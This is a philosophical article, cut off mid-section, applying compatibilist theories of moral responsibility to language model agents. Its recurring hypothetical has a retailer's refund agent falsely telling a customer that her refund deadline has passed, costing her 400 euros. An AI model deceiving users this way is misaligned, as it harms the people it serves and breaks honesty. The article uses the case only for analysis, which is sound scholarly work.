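# Compatibilist accounts of moral responsibility applied to language model agents

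## Moral responsibility, compatibilism and language model agents

A person is morally responsible for an action when others can properly praise or blame her for it. Normal adults can be responsible for what they do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* reports the usual view that young children and animals cannot. Compatibilism is the view that moral responsibility can exist even if earlier causes fix every action. Compatibilist theories therefore base responsibility on how an action comes about, for example through a process that responds to reasons or expresses what the agent cares about. Philosophers built these theories for human beings, but little in them explicitly depends on what an agent is made of, so one can also apply them to language model agents. A language model agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text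 to predict what comes next) running in a loop with tools, memory and instructions to carry out tasks.

### Determinism and the ability to do otherwise

Causal determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, a person who tells a lie at noon was bound to do so, given the state of the world before her birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates two ways in which this seems to threaten responsibility. First, if people act freely only when they could have done otherwise, and determinism rules that out, then nobody acts freely under determinism. Second, a free agent may have to be the ultimate source of her action, so that something necessary for it begins with her, but under determinism, conditions sufficient for everything she does existed long before she was born.

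The worry about alternatives rests on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she was able to do something else. Everyday excuses support this principle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch in a cafeteria. Most people would blame him, but most would stop if they learned that a bully had forced him or that a neurological disorder had compelled him.

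Early compatibilists accepted the principle that moral responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and tried to show that an agent in a deterministic world can have that ability. They proposed that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to, which determinism does not rule out. This proposal fails in cases of compulsion. For example, Danielle has a condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to, so it seems plainly wrong to say she was able to pick it up. Some philosophers still defend refined versions of the analysis, while others gave up the principle.

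### Frankfurt's case and semicompatibilism

Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make sure that Jones decides and acts as Black wishes. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

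Jones could not have done otherwise. But everything happened just as it would have without Black, so Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been if Black had been absent. Something can make an action unavoidable without helping to bring it about. Frankfurt noted that a programmed machine, or natural forces with no design behind them, could take Black's place.

Carl Ginet and David Widerker pressed a well-known objection to the example in the 1990s. Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to do, such as the facial twitch Frankfurt suggested. If the twitch is a sure sign because existing causes already settle the choice, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will not grant that Jones is responsible. If nothing settles the choice, Jones may still decide differently after the twitch, so he has an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have built more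 elaborate cases to avoid both problems, and the debate over them continues. The example does not prove compatibilism, but it does make it hard to see why a missing alternative should excuse someone when its absence had no influence on what he did.

John Martin Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, developed this thought into a general position by distinguishing two kinds of control. In one case, a driver wants to turn right and steers right, but could have steered left. In a second case, the steering has a hidden fault, so the car would turn right in the same way even if she tried to go left. Unaware of the fault, she wants to turn right and steers right as before. She guides the car in both cases, which Fischer calls guidance control. She has regulative control, the power to make the car go elsewhere, only in the first. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control,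 and the sections on reasons-responsiveness and ownership give its exact conditions.

The resulting view, called semicompatibilism, is that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility whether or not it takes away the ability to do otherwise. Even if responsibility doesn't require that ability, the worry about origins remains. Fischer accepts that determinism might exclude responsibility directly, rather than by removing alternatives, but argues separately that no feature of deterministic causation does so. Many incompatibilists remain unpersuaded, and the conclusions that follow about language model agents depend on some compatibilist theory being right.

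Fischer is partly motivated by the idea that our standing as responsible agents should not "hang on a thread". He would not change his mind about whether people are responsible for what they do if physicists found that the laws of nature carry probabilities of 100 per cent, or 99 per cent.

Most theories of moral responsibility require both control and knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* loosely describes the knowledge condition, often called the epistemic condition, as a cognitive or intellectual property that the agent must have. Suppose Kurt took John's lunch, reasonably mistaking it for his own. He fully controlled his choice and movements, but blame seems misplaced because he did not know, in the relevant sense, what he was doing. However, a person who deliberately avoided finding out may be to blame for her ignorance and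 for what she did because of it, though philosophers disagree about whether she must have known, when she avoided finding out, that she was doing wrong.

### Senses of responsibility

Even if an agent meets both conditions, it is unclear what calling it responsible commits anyone to. Gary Watson distinguished two things people may mean. An action is attributable to an agent when it reveals something about her that others can morally assess. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* summarizes this as the action expressing who she is and where she stands on questions of value. An agent is accountable when demands, resentment or sanctions are fitting, which raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. For example, a man whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others may act from real cruelty that is attributable to him, but whether others may fairly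 sanction him for it is a separate question.

David Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that a complete theory needs a third conception, answerability, which applies when others can ask an agent to justify what she did. In later work, described in Talbert's (2016) review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker gave each conception its own object and family of responses. Attributability concerns character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgment, and the fitting responses include pride and regret. The agent must be able to say why she did one thing instead of another, so she must be able to see the considerations on the other side as reasons. Accountability concerns regard for other people, and the fitting responses are anger and gratitude. It requires some capacity to take up another person's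 point of view or to feel what they feel.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. On Shoemaker's account, a psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty although anger at him is out of place, because he cannot grasp what the anger demands. It may be fair to demand that an adult with a mild intellectual disability feel what she has done, even where it would be unfair to criticize her judgment. Someone who acts on a whim can show a lack of regard without revealing anything about her character. Perhaps a machine can also be responsible in only some senses, in which case the question of whether an AI agent is responsible may not have a plain yes or no answer.

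Some philosophers, known as attributionists, reject this division. They include T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, who hold that an agent is open to blame if her action reflects her evaluative judgments, regardless of her upbringing or her ability to recognise the wrong. On this view, an artificial agent would be blameworthy for bad conduct that reflected evaluative judgments of its own, whereas on Watson and Shoemaker's view it might be only a fitting object of disdain.

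Causal responsibility requires less than any of these. A toddler can cause a fire. A person who flips a switch can cause an explosion, but she may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it. Legal liability is different again, because courts and legislatures set its terms for their own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an emotionally disturbed man who kills in response to a mild provocation. Under criminal law he is guilty of murder because a reasonable person would have ignored the provocation, but a moral judgment might make allowance for his emotional state. The law can also require a company to pay compensation when no individual in it did anything wrong.

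### How a language model agent produces an action

A language model agent is built around a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In the first, an algorithm adjusts them until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The second stage, post-training, gives the model its character and goals. It includes reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score. The weights normally stay fixed when a business later uses the model.

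The business writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes ahead of any conversation. The system prompt, the user's messages, any documents the software has fetched and the results of earlier steps together make up the context, the text from which the network computes what comes next. For every token *i* in its vocabulary the network computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

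*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T* is a setting called the temperature. When it is low, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and raising it gives less likely tokens a larger share. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the context and repeats the computation. Many models generate intermediate reasoning this way before they answer.

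Some of the tokens may form a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as look up an order or pay out money. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the loop continues. The weights, instructions, context and a series of random draws therefore together produce an agent's refusal of a refund.

The draws usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, which is deterministic, so with the same starting number and the same context the agent will produce the same output, apart from small numerical variations in the hardware. Language model agents are therefore very close to a working example of an agent whose actions are determined. An incompatibilist can deny on this ground alone that they are responsible. Replacing the generator with a source of true physical randomness would hardly change that verdict, since it would add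 chance but not control. The replacement should make no difference on Fischer's view either. If a language model agent is not responsible on his view, the reason cannot simply be that its outputs are predictable in principle or partly random.

### The responsibility gap

Interest in whether machines themselves could be responsible grew largely out of the difficulty of holding people responsible for what machines do. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the principle that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control. This principle is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The operator knows from the manual what to expect, so she is responsible for the results as long as the machine works to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Matthias argued that this division of responsibility fails for machines that learn.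 He imagined an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and considerable financial damage follows. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. Even a proof that waiting times will eventually approach an optimum would not rule out such errors, because they are part of how the system learns.

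Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. He called this the responsibility gap.

Matthias infers too quickly that someone who could not predict a particular error had no control. He allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of the dangers, and people are often held responsible for risks they knowingly create even when they could not have foreseen the exact harm. Language model agents also fit his description imperfectly. His most striking cases involve machines that keep learning while they operate, whereas the weights of a deployed language model normally do not change. His other complaint applies better to language models, because nobody can tell from a large table of weights what the network will do, and the contexts it will encounter are too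 varied to test in advance.

A related difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute to a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. A language model agent can raise both problems at once, because one company may train the model, another may build the agent around it and a third may write its instructions.

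Matthias considered only human responsibility. In a 2007 paper called *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow also considered whether the machine might be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He rejected the programmer and the commanding officer as candidates because they lack sufficient control over what the weapon chooses to do. He also rejected the machine, arguing that responsibility requires that punishment be possible and that nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

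That last step turns a question about responsibility into one about consciousness, which has two relevant meanings. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Sparrow's objection concerns phenomenal consciousness. It bears most directly on accountability, where sanctions are at stake. It is less obvious that an agent must be capable of suffering for its actions to reveal its character or call for a justification.

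### The refund case

This section applies each theory to the same hypothetical case. A retailer uses a language model agent to handle refund requests. The system prompt instructs the agent to keep refund costs down but does not tell it to deceive anyone. A customer asks to return a purchase that cost 400 euros. The agent makes a tool call to the retailer's order database, and the record returned to its context shows that the refund deadline has not passed. The agent then tells the customer that the deadline has passed. The customer believes the message, gives up the claim and loses the 400 euros. Nobody at the retailer read the message before it was sent.

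The agent's false message led to the loss. Whether the agent is morally responsible depends on facts that this description leaves out, such as what it would have written if the reasons for honesty had been stronger, and whether its message expressed anything like indifference to the customer.

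## Agency, choice and what counts as the agent

Blaming the retailer's agent for its false message makes sense only if the agent acted in sending it, and did not merely cause the loss. It must also be clear what "the agent" refers to. The candidates in the refund case include the model's weights, which are also used in many other conversations, the computation that ran for a few seconds, the polite character produced by post-training, and the larger system, which includes the retailer's prompt and database.

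### List's conditions for free will

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a checklist for deciding whether a system makes choices. On his account something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it can act toward goals on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: different courses of action are open to it.
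- *Causal control*: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List takes these conditions from ordinary and legal practice. A judge who convicts someone of a planned crime asks whether he had the ordinary powers of choice and control that a sleepwalker lacks, not whether he could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character.

List's definitions of belief and desire are undemanding. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. The retailer's agent believed that the deadline was still open if an internal state represented the date in the order record and guided the agent's behaviour. It wanted to save money if it ranked outcomes with fewer refunds above outcomes with more.

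Causal control depends on two conditionals. An intention is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the intention, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. In the refund case, one could delete the instruction about costs and see whether the agent gives the right date. One could then restore the instruction, vary the customer's name and wording, and see whether the agent still gives the wrong date. If both conditionals hold, the aim of saving money explains the message. If the false date appears only when the order record lists its fields in a certain sequence, the low-level processing explains it better, and the agent did not control what it wrote.

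List tests whether a system meets the conditions by adapting Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting something's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour this stance predicts usefully and extensively. List treats such success only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. If the hypothesis that a system is a choosing agent best explains its behaviour, an observer has reason to think that it really is one, much as physicists have reason to believe in gravity.

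The standard for "best" changed between versions of *Can AI systems have free will?*. The preprint (List 2024) required that it be indispensable to view the system as an agent. The later version requires good explanatory reasons for doing so, though List still withholds free will unless the explanation in terms of choice is clearly superior to its rivals. This condition excludes a chess computer, which one can describe as a fixed function from board positions to next positions. But nobody could write out that function position by position, so in practice one defines it by the objective that the program maximises. List concedes in a footnote that doing so may bring back the language of choice, which would weaken the case for excluding the chess computer.

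Language model agents are a stronger case, since an observer can learn almost nothing from a list of billions of weights about why an agent wrote one message and not another. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses a model that makes up the name "Marion Starlight" and uses it for Robespierre. The hypothesis that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre explains what it has written and predicts its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that everyday practice gives a defeasible reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, but that claims about conscious experience require much more care. A sceptic can point out that models contradict themselves from one prompt to the next, which an agent with stable beliefs would not do. List treats this as a largely empirical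 question to settle for each system.

### Determinism, sampling and the ability to do otherwise

Unlike Frankfurt and Fischer, List requires alternative possibilities. Dennett sided with Frankfurt and Fischer in some of his work and cited Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other and yet seems to be the author of his stand. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

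List reconciles alternatives with determinism by holding that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let *s* be the complete state of the retailer's agent and the computers that run it, down to the last number, and let a rule *f* give the next complete state. Let σ(*s*) be a coarser description, in terms of what the agent believes, wants and does. Many complete states share the same coarse description *m*, so the outcomes open to an agent in *m* are

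Poss(*m*) = { σ(*f*(*s*)) : σ(*s*) = *m* }

Each complete state has exactly one successor, but Poss(*m*) can have several members. Suppose *m* is that the agent has read the order record, knows that the deadline has not passed, and aims to keep costs down. Many contexts fit that description but differ in the customer's name, the wording of the request and the random seed. If some of them lead to a true answer and others to a false one, both answers are possible for the agent, even though its exact state allows only one.

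An incompatibilist will object that the agent is always in one exact state, and that leaving out details cannot create a power to act differently. Tomorrow's weather is also open if one describes today's loosely enough. List can answer that options are part of the best explanation of an agent's behaviour but not of the weather. That answer justifies referring to options when explaining behaviour, but it gives less support to the claim that anyone deserves blame for not taking an option that their exact state ruled out. People who accept Frankfurt's conclusion do not need agent-level possibility.

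If List is right, giving the same answer every time, as an agent running at a very low temperature does, doesn't rule out choice. On his view, being predictable doesn't rule it out either. List's friends know that he prefers non-alcoholic drinks and can predict what he will order, but he still chooses it.

Whether random sampling takes away an agent's control depends on the token scores and the temperature setting. Suppose the agent has written "The deadline has" and only two continuations are likely, "passed" and "not", with the score for "passed" higher by 3. At a temperature of 1, the software draws "passed" about 95 per cent of the time. This falls to 82 per cent at a temperature of 2 and rises to 99.8 per cent at 0.5. The network ranks the two tokens the same way at every temperature, but the temperature, which the agent did not choose, determines how often the software draws the lower-ranked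 token.

An online essay, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, compares sampling to a person who writes down five things she might do, gives each a probability, and commits herself to whatever a random device selects. If the device selects a walk, the walk is still hers, because she wrote the list. The comparison is imperfect because she agreed to follow the device, while the retailer's agent agreed to nothing. The software also draws one token at a time, so an early draw such as "Unfortunately" can change the probabilities of everything after it. Still, the comparison correctly treats chance as selecting among options the agent has already weighted. If the agent would lie in 95 of 100 reruns of the same context, its aims and beliefs explain the lie. If it would lie in 50, they explain why a lie was likely but not why this customer received one, and the agent does not meet List's requirement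 that the same intention lead to the same action in similar circumstances.

### Do current agents have free will?

Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applied the three conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. These agents create goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics to what they perceive. His examples were Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone that has the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. Martela concluded that both meet all three conditions and so have "functional free will".

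List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but objects to the label. Martela distinguishes functional from physical free will, and List worries that this makes the functional kind look like a lesser one. List holds that there is only one kind, which exists at the level of agents rather than physics. He also leaves open whether any current system has it. The fictional drone is weak evidence that one does, because its inventor decides what it can do. Voyager is real, but List allows that judgments of free will may come in degrees, so judging that Voyager has free will would not settle how rich its choices are.

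Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that a system can have to different extents. These capacities include representing the environment, pursuing goals, assigning expected values to actions, planning, learning from error and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner has them to a small extent. Language model agents have them to a greater extent, but people still set most of their final goals and leave them to form sub-goals and plans. The refund case fits this description, since the retailer set the goal of keeping costs down and the agent came up with deceiving the customer as a means. The wrong was in the means, so the retailer's setting the goal does not show that the agent made no choice.

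List denies that free will is enough for moral responsibility. He uses the term descriptively, for any agent whose behavior can be explained in terms of choice, which plausibly includes great apes. Responsibility also requires moral agency, including a capacity for moral cognition, which non-human animals largely lack. List considers free will necessary for responsibility because moral agency cannot exist without it. Frankfurt and Fischer would dispute that it is necessary, since free will in List's sense includes having alternatives. On List's account, the retailer's agent may have chosen to lie and still not be responsible, if it could not grasp why lying to a customer is wrong.

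### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible at all. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency.
2. Agency of that kind requires intrinsic intentionality and an ability to take actions as one's own.
3. Such agency constitutes the free will that matters for responsibility.
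4. Systems built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The conclusion follows even without the premise about free will. That premise mainly shows how much Keshet's notion of free will differs from List's, since an ape could have free will on List's account without being able to answer for a commitment. Keshet and List can agree about everything a language model does and still disagree about whether it has free will.

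Keshet supports the premise about commitment by contrasting deliberately deceiving someone with causing harm during an epileptic seizure. The deception expresses a commitment to a course of action, while the seizure does not. However, people also blame a father who forgets to collect his child from school, even though he never committed himself to leaving the child there. The premise is more plausible for lies, which are the subject of the refund case.

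Intentionality is the property of being about something. Keshet calls it intrinsic if the state has meaning for the subject who is in it, and derived if the meaning comes from outside interpreters. Someone who sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought with intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer reading of 22°C lacks it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he needs a criterion for which physical systems have it. If the criterion is the difference between error and malfunction, the refund case is awkward for him. An agent that misread the date and an agent that represented it correctly but wrote the opposite have gone wrong in different ways, and "malfunction" does not capture the difference. If the criterion is phenomenal consciousness, the argument depends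 on something that Keshet's premises do not mention.

Most of the technical argument supports the premise about transformers. Keshet writes that developers train these models to predict the next token of human text, always supplying the true preceding tokens (a method called teacher forcing), and that sampling plays no part until the model is in use. This is right about the first stage of training, which minimises

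*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and the tokens *x* come from existing text. It is wrong about reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected reward

*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*c*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from *p*_θ(· | *c*)

In the simplest method, the model samples an answer *y* to a task *c*, and the training algorithm changes the weights in the direction *R*(*c*, *y*) ∇ log *p*_θ(*y* | *c*), averaged over many samples, where *R* is the reward. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes two uses of this technique. In one, harmful or offensive outputs earn a negative reward. In the other, the model attempts mathematical proofs and programming problems that a computer can check, and learns to backtrack from dead ends, try other approaches and persist until it succeeds. The paper adds that models with much training of this kind seem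 inclined, not just able, to pursue goals.

Current agents therefore learn from their own samples, and for checkable tasks the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether it resembles human text. This removes Keshet's reason for saying that their competence comes only from the statistics of language. Learning this way does not show that an agent endorses anything, since a reward can make an agent better at deceiving customers.

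Keshet also holds that each output comes from a computation without self-reference or ownership. Two findings suggest that this description is too simple. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the first, which comes from work by Lindsey and colleagues. Claude had to complete a rhyme with "grab it", and an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before it began the second line. The feature then steered the wording toward that ending. It resembled an intention in that it came before the action, guided it and brought about what it represented.

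The second finding comes from Beckmann and Butlin's own small experiment. A language model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and uses them to compute later tokens. They gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had come to describe itself as conscious. They then slightly altered the stored results for the assistant's own tokens only, and left the text unchanged. When they asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. The model's description of itself therefore depended partly on the stored results from its own earlier turns. This is a thin kind of self-reference, shown in one preliminary test, and it falls well short of standing by a commitment.

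Keshet replies to compatibilists that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what language model agents do. But a mechanism can have a statistical description at one level and respond to reasons at another, just as a brain that responds to reasons can also be described in terms of firing neurons. Whether a given agent's mechanism responds to reasons depends on what it would do if the reasons were different, and the architecture alone does not determine that.

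A stronger objection concerns consistency. A model may produce text in one context saying that people ought to keep promises and text in another justifying breaking them, with no means of reconciling the two. However, two people who disagree about promises are not incoherent, so the example counts against an agent only if the same agent produced both outputs.

### What could answer for the lie afterwards

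John Locke called "person" a forensic term, because others can hold someone to account only if she persists over time. Suppose the customer in the refund case finds out the next day that the deadline had not passed, and complains.

A model's weights still exist after a conversation ends, but they hold no trace of it. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects the view that users talk to the weights. As Beckmann and Butlin report his reasons, a model is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one context to another. Particular machines are no better as candidates, because one machine may serve many conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California.

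Chalmers concludes that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether its agency, beliefs and desires are real. It resembles an online shopping cart, which runs on many machines but still holds what a customer put in it earlier. Jonathan Birch objects that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because only the transcript links one step to the next. A patient who sees a different doctor at every visit does not have a single doctor just because each one has read the full notes. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree, arguing that a character can be a real pattern that persists even when several running models help produce it.

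Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch that the cache carries much more than notes. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and some of these links can carry plans like the one for "rabbit". When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript. The result is almost identical if the weights are the same, but not if the model is different. A new model that took over the rhyme after "His hunger" might well plan a different last word. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count a new mind whenever the model changes, while Chalmers's thread continues.

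This disagreement affects who could answer the customer. If the retailer reopens the transcript with the same weights, the computation rebuilds nearly the same states that led to the false message. The agent that replies is then either the same one or a close reconstruction, and it can draw on those states to explain the message, though its explanation may still be inaccurate. If the retailer changed models overnight, Chalmers's view implies that the same agent replies. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, a different agent replies and can only guess at the first agent's reasons from the transcript. If the retailer has deleted the transcript, both views imply that the agent that sent the message no longer exists to reply. A Lawfare article likens a paused conversation to dreamless sleep, provided someone eventually resumes it, and treats rerunning a conversation from an earlier point as a harder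 case. If the retailer reran this conversation from just before the lie and the agent told the truth, the two branches would share a past, but only the original would contain the lie.

The agent could also be the trained character. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously a view on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a particular persona, so that one assistant is present in every conversation where that persona is active. The assistant that serves the next customer would then be the one that lied, though it would not remember lying. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) denies that consistent traits across instances amount to the persistent identity that accountability requires. This objection is persuasive if the customer wants the liar to explain itself, but less so if she wants to know what the lie reveals, because the same disposition to deceive may be at work in the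 next conversation. The persona view depends on personas having fairly sharp boundaries inside the network, and the evidence for that is still partial.

Finally, the agent may be the whole system. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argued that it at least makes sense to ask whether a dialogue system has beliefs, even if the bare model inside it has none. List similarly attributes free will to the whole system rather than the computer, just as people attribute it to a person rather than her brain. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an element of an agent's identity, such as a concern for privacy, cannot constrain the next action unless the surrounding software makes it effectively present. If that means present in the text, the claim is too strong, because weights can hold goals too, as *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points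 out. The same work notes that an agent may keep its history when its underlying model changes. The retailer's system could therefore look up the conversation after a change of model, admit the error and issue the refund. But the retailer writes the system's prompt, keeps its records and chooses its model, so the system's answer would be hard to tell apart from the retailer's own.

Sanctions raise the same difficulty. Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI system's action to some human, from thick identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. A penalty can deter the agent itself only if there is thick identity, because the penalty must reach whatever acted. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that AI agents lack the "identity friction" that keeps people within reach of sanctions, since an agent could copy itself and acquire new credentials.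 In the refund case, deleting the conversation would remove the instance that lied but leave the next one just as likely to lie. Retraining the weights would change every conversation, including those in which the agent had been honest.

Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct way of individuating these systems, and different senses of responsibility seem to favour different candidates. A judgment about what the lie reveals applies most naturally to the trained character. The instance that wrote the message is best placed to give its reasons, while a demand for repair has to go to something that lasts, such as the whole system. If the retailer replaces the model but keeps its transcripts, the old character may be gone, and only the old weights, run on the old transcript, could reconstruct the states behind the lie. The system could still pay back the 400 euros, but it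 would contain neither the old character nor the old weights.

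## Reasons-responsiveness

Suppose the customer in the refund case had written that she needed the 400 euros for rent. If the retailer's agent would then have given her the right date, its false message came from a process that can take her interests into account. If it would have sent the same message whatever she wrote, blaming it seems closer to blaming a stopped clock. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) turned this difference into a precise condition on responsibility in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*.

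On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that actually leads to the action. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, cites two of their examples, ordinary practical reasoning and deliberation involving an irresistible desire. A well-formed habit also counts, so the agent need not deliberate. Whether the mechanism is the agent's own depends on its history. Responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action.

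### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

One tests whether a mechanism responds to reasons by holding the mechanism fixed and varying the reasons. Frankfurt's case shows why the mechanism has to stay fixed. Black would have made Jones perform the action however good Jones's reasons against it were, but only by replacing Jones's deliberation with a different process. If that deliberation had run undisturbed, with better reasons against the action, it might well have led Jones to decide differently.

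Let *K* be the kind of mechanism that led the agent to do *A*, and let *S* be the set of possible scenarios in which *K* operates and there is sufficient reason not to do *A*. *N* contains the scenarios in *S* that are most like what actually happened. *R*(*w*) means that in scenario *w* the agent recognises the reason not to do *A*. *D*(*w*) means that the agent recognises it and, for that reason, chooses and does something else. The three strengths of responsiveness are then:

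- *Strong*: ∀*w* ∈ *N*, *D*(*w*). If there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise it and act on it.
- *Weak*: ∃*w* ∈ *S*, *D*(*w*). There is at least one scenario in which the agent does so.
- *Moderate*: { *w* ∈ *S* : *R*(*w*) } forms an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons, and ∃*w* ∈ *S*, *D*(*w*).

Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement for moral responsibility. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Thomas, who promised to collect a friend from the airport but stayed at home to watch a film he had already seen many times. He knew that his promise obliged him to go. The actual scenario is therefore in *S*, and no other scenario is closer to it, so Thomas is not strongly responsive. The same is true of everyone who knowingly acts against a sufficient reason, so a theory that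 required strong responsiveness would excuse them all.

Weak responsiveness is too low a standard for moral responsibility. In one of the book's cases, a man kills passengers on a ferry with a saber, and would have held back only in one bizarre circumstance that had nothing to do with the wrongness of killing. He is weakly responsive, but he seems too far out of touch with reasons to be responsible. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter with a similar defect and notes that Fischer and Ravizza call this difficulty the "problem of strange patterns".

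The pattern clause in moderate responsiveness addresses the saber killer case. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the clause with a version of Fischer and Ravizza's ticket case. Someone buys a concert ticket for 50 dollars. She would have recognised a price of 5 million dollars as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of 6 million. Unless she has an explanation that makes sense of this, she does not seem to understand how price bears on buying. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a third party who knows the agent's values and beliefs and interviews her about such cases. The pattern has to make sense to this interviewer, though it may include some mistakes, because everyone makes them.

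The pattern must also include moral reasons. A clever animal may respond consistently to food and danger without recognising that another creature's pain is a reason not to hurt it. Without this requirement, such an animal could qualify as morally responsible.

Reactivity has to meet a much lower standard, because Fischer and Ravizza hold that it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. On their view, recognising different reasons may take different kinds of understanding, but acting on them takes the same general power, so a single case of acting on a reason to do otherwise proves that the agent has it. That reason need not be a moral one. Someone who sees that stealing is wrong but would refrain only if a guard were watching can still be responsible for stealing.

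### The agoraphobic man and the man who slaps

Alfred Mele attacked the low standard for reactivity with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. If his house had been on fire that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding, because he fears fire even more. This one scenario is enough to make Fred's mechanism weakly reactive, so the standard seems to imply that he is responsible for staying at home.

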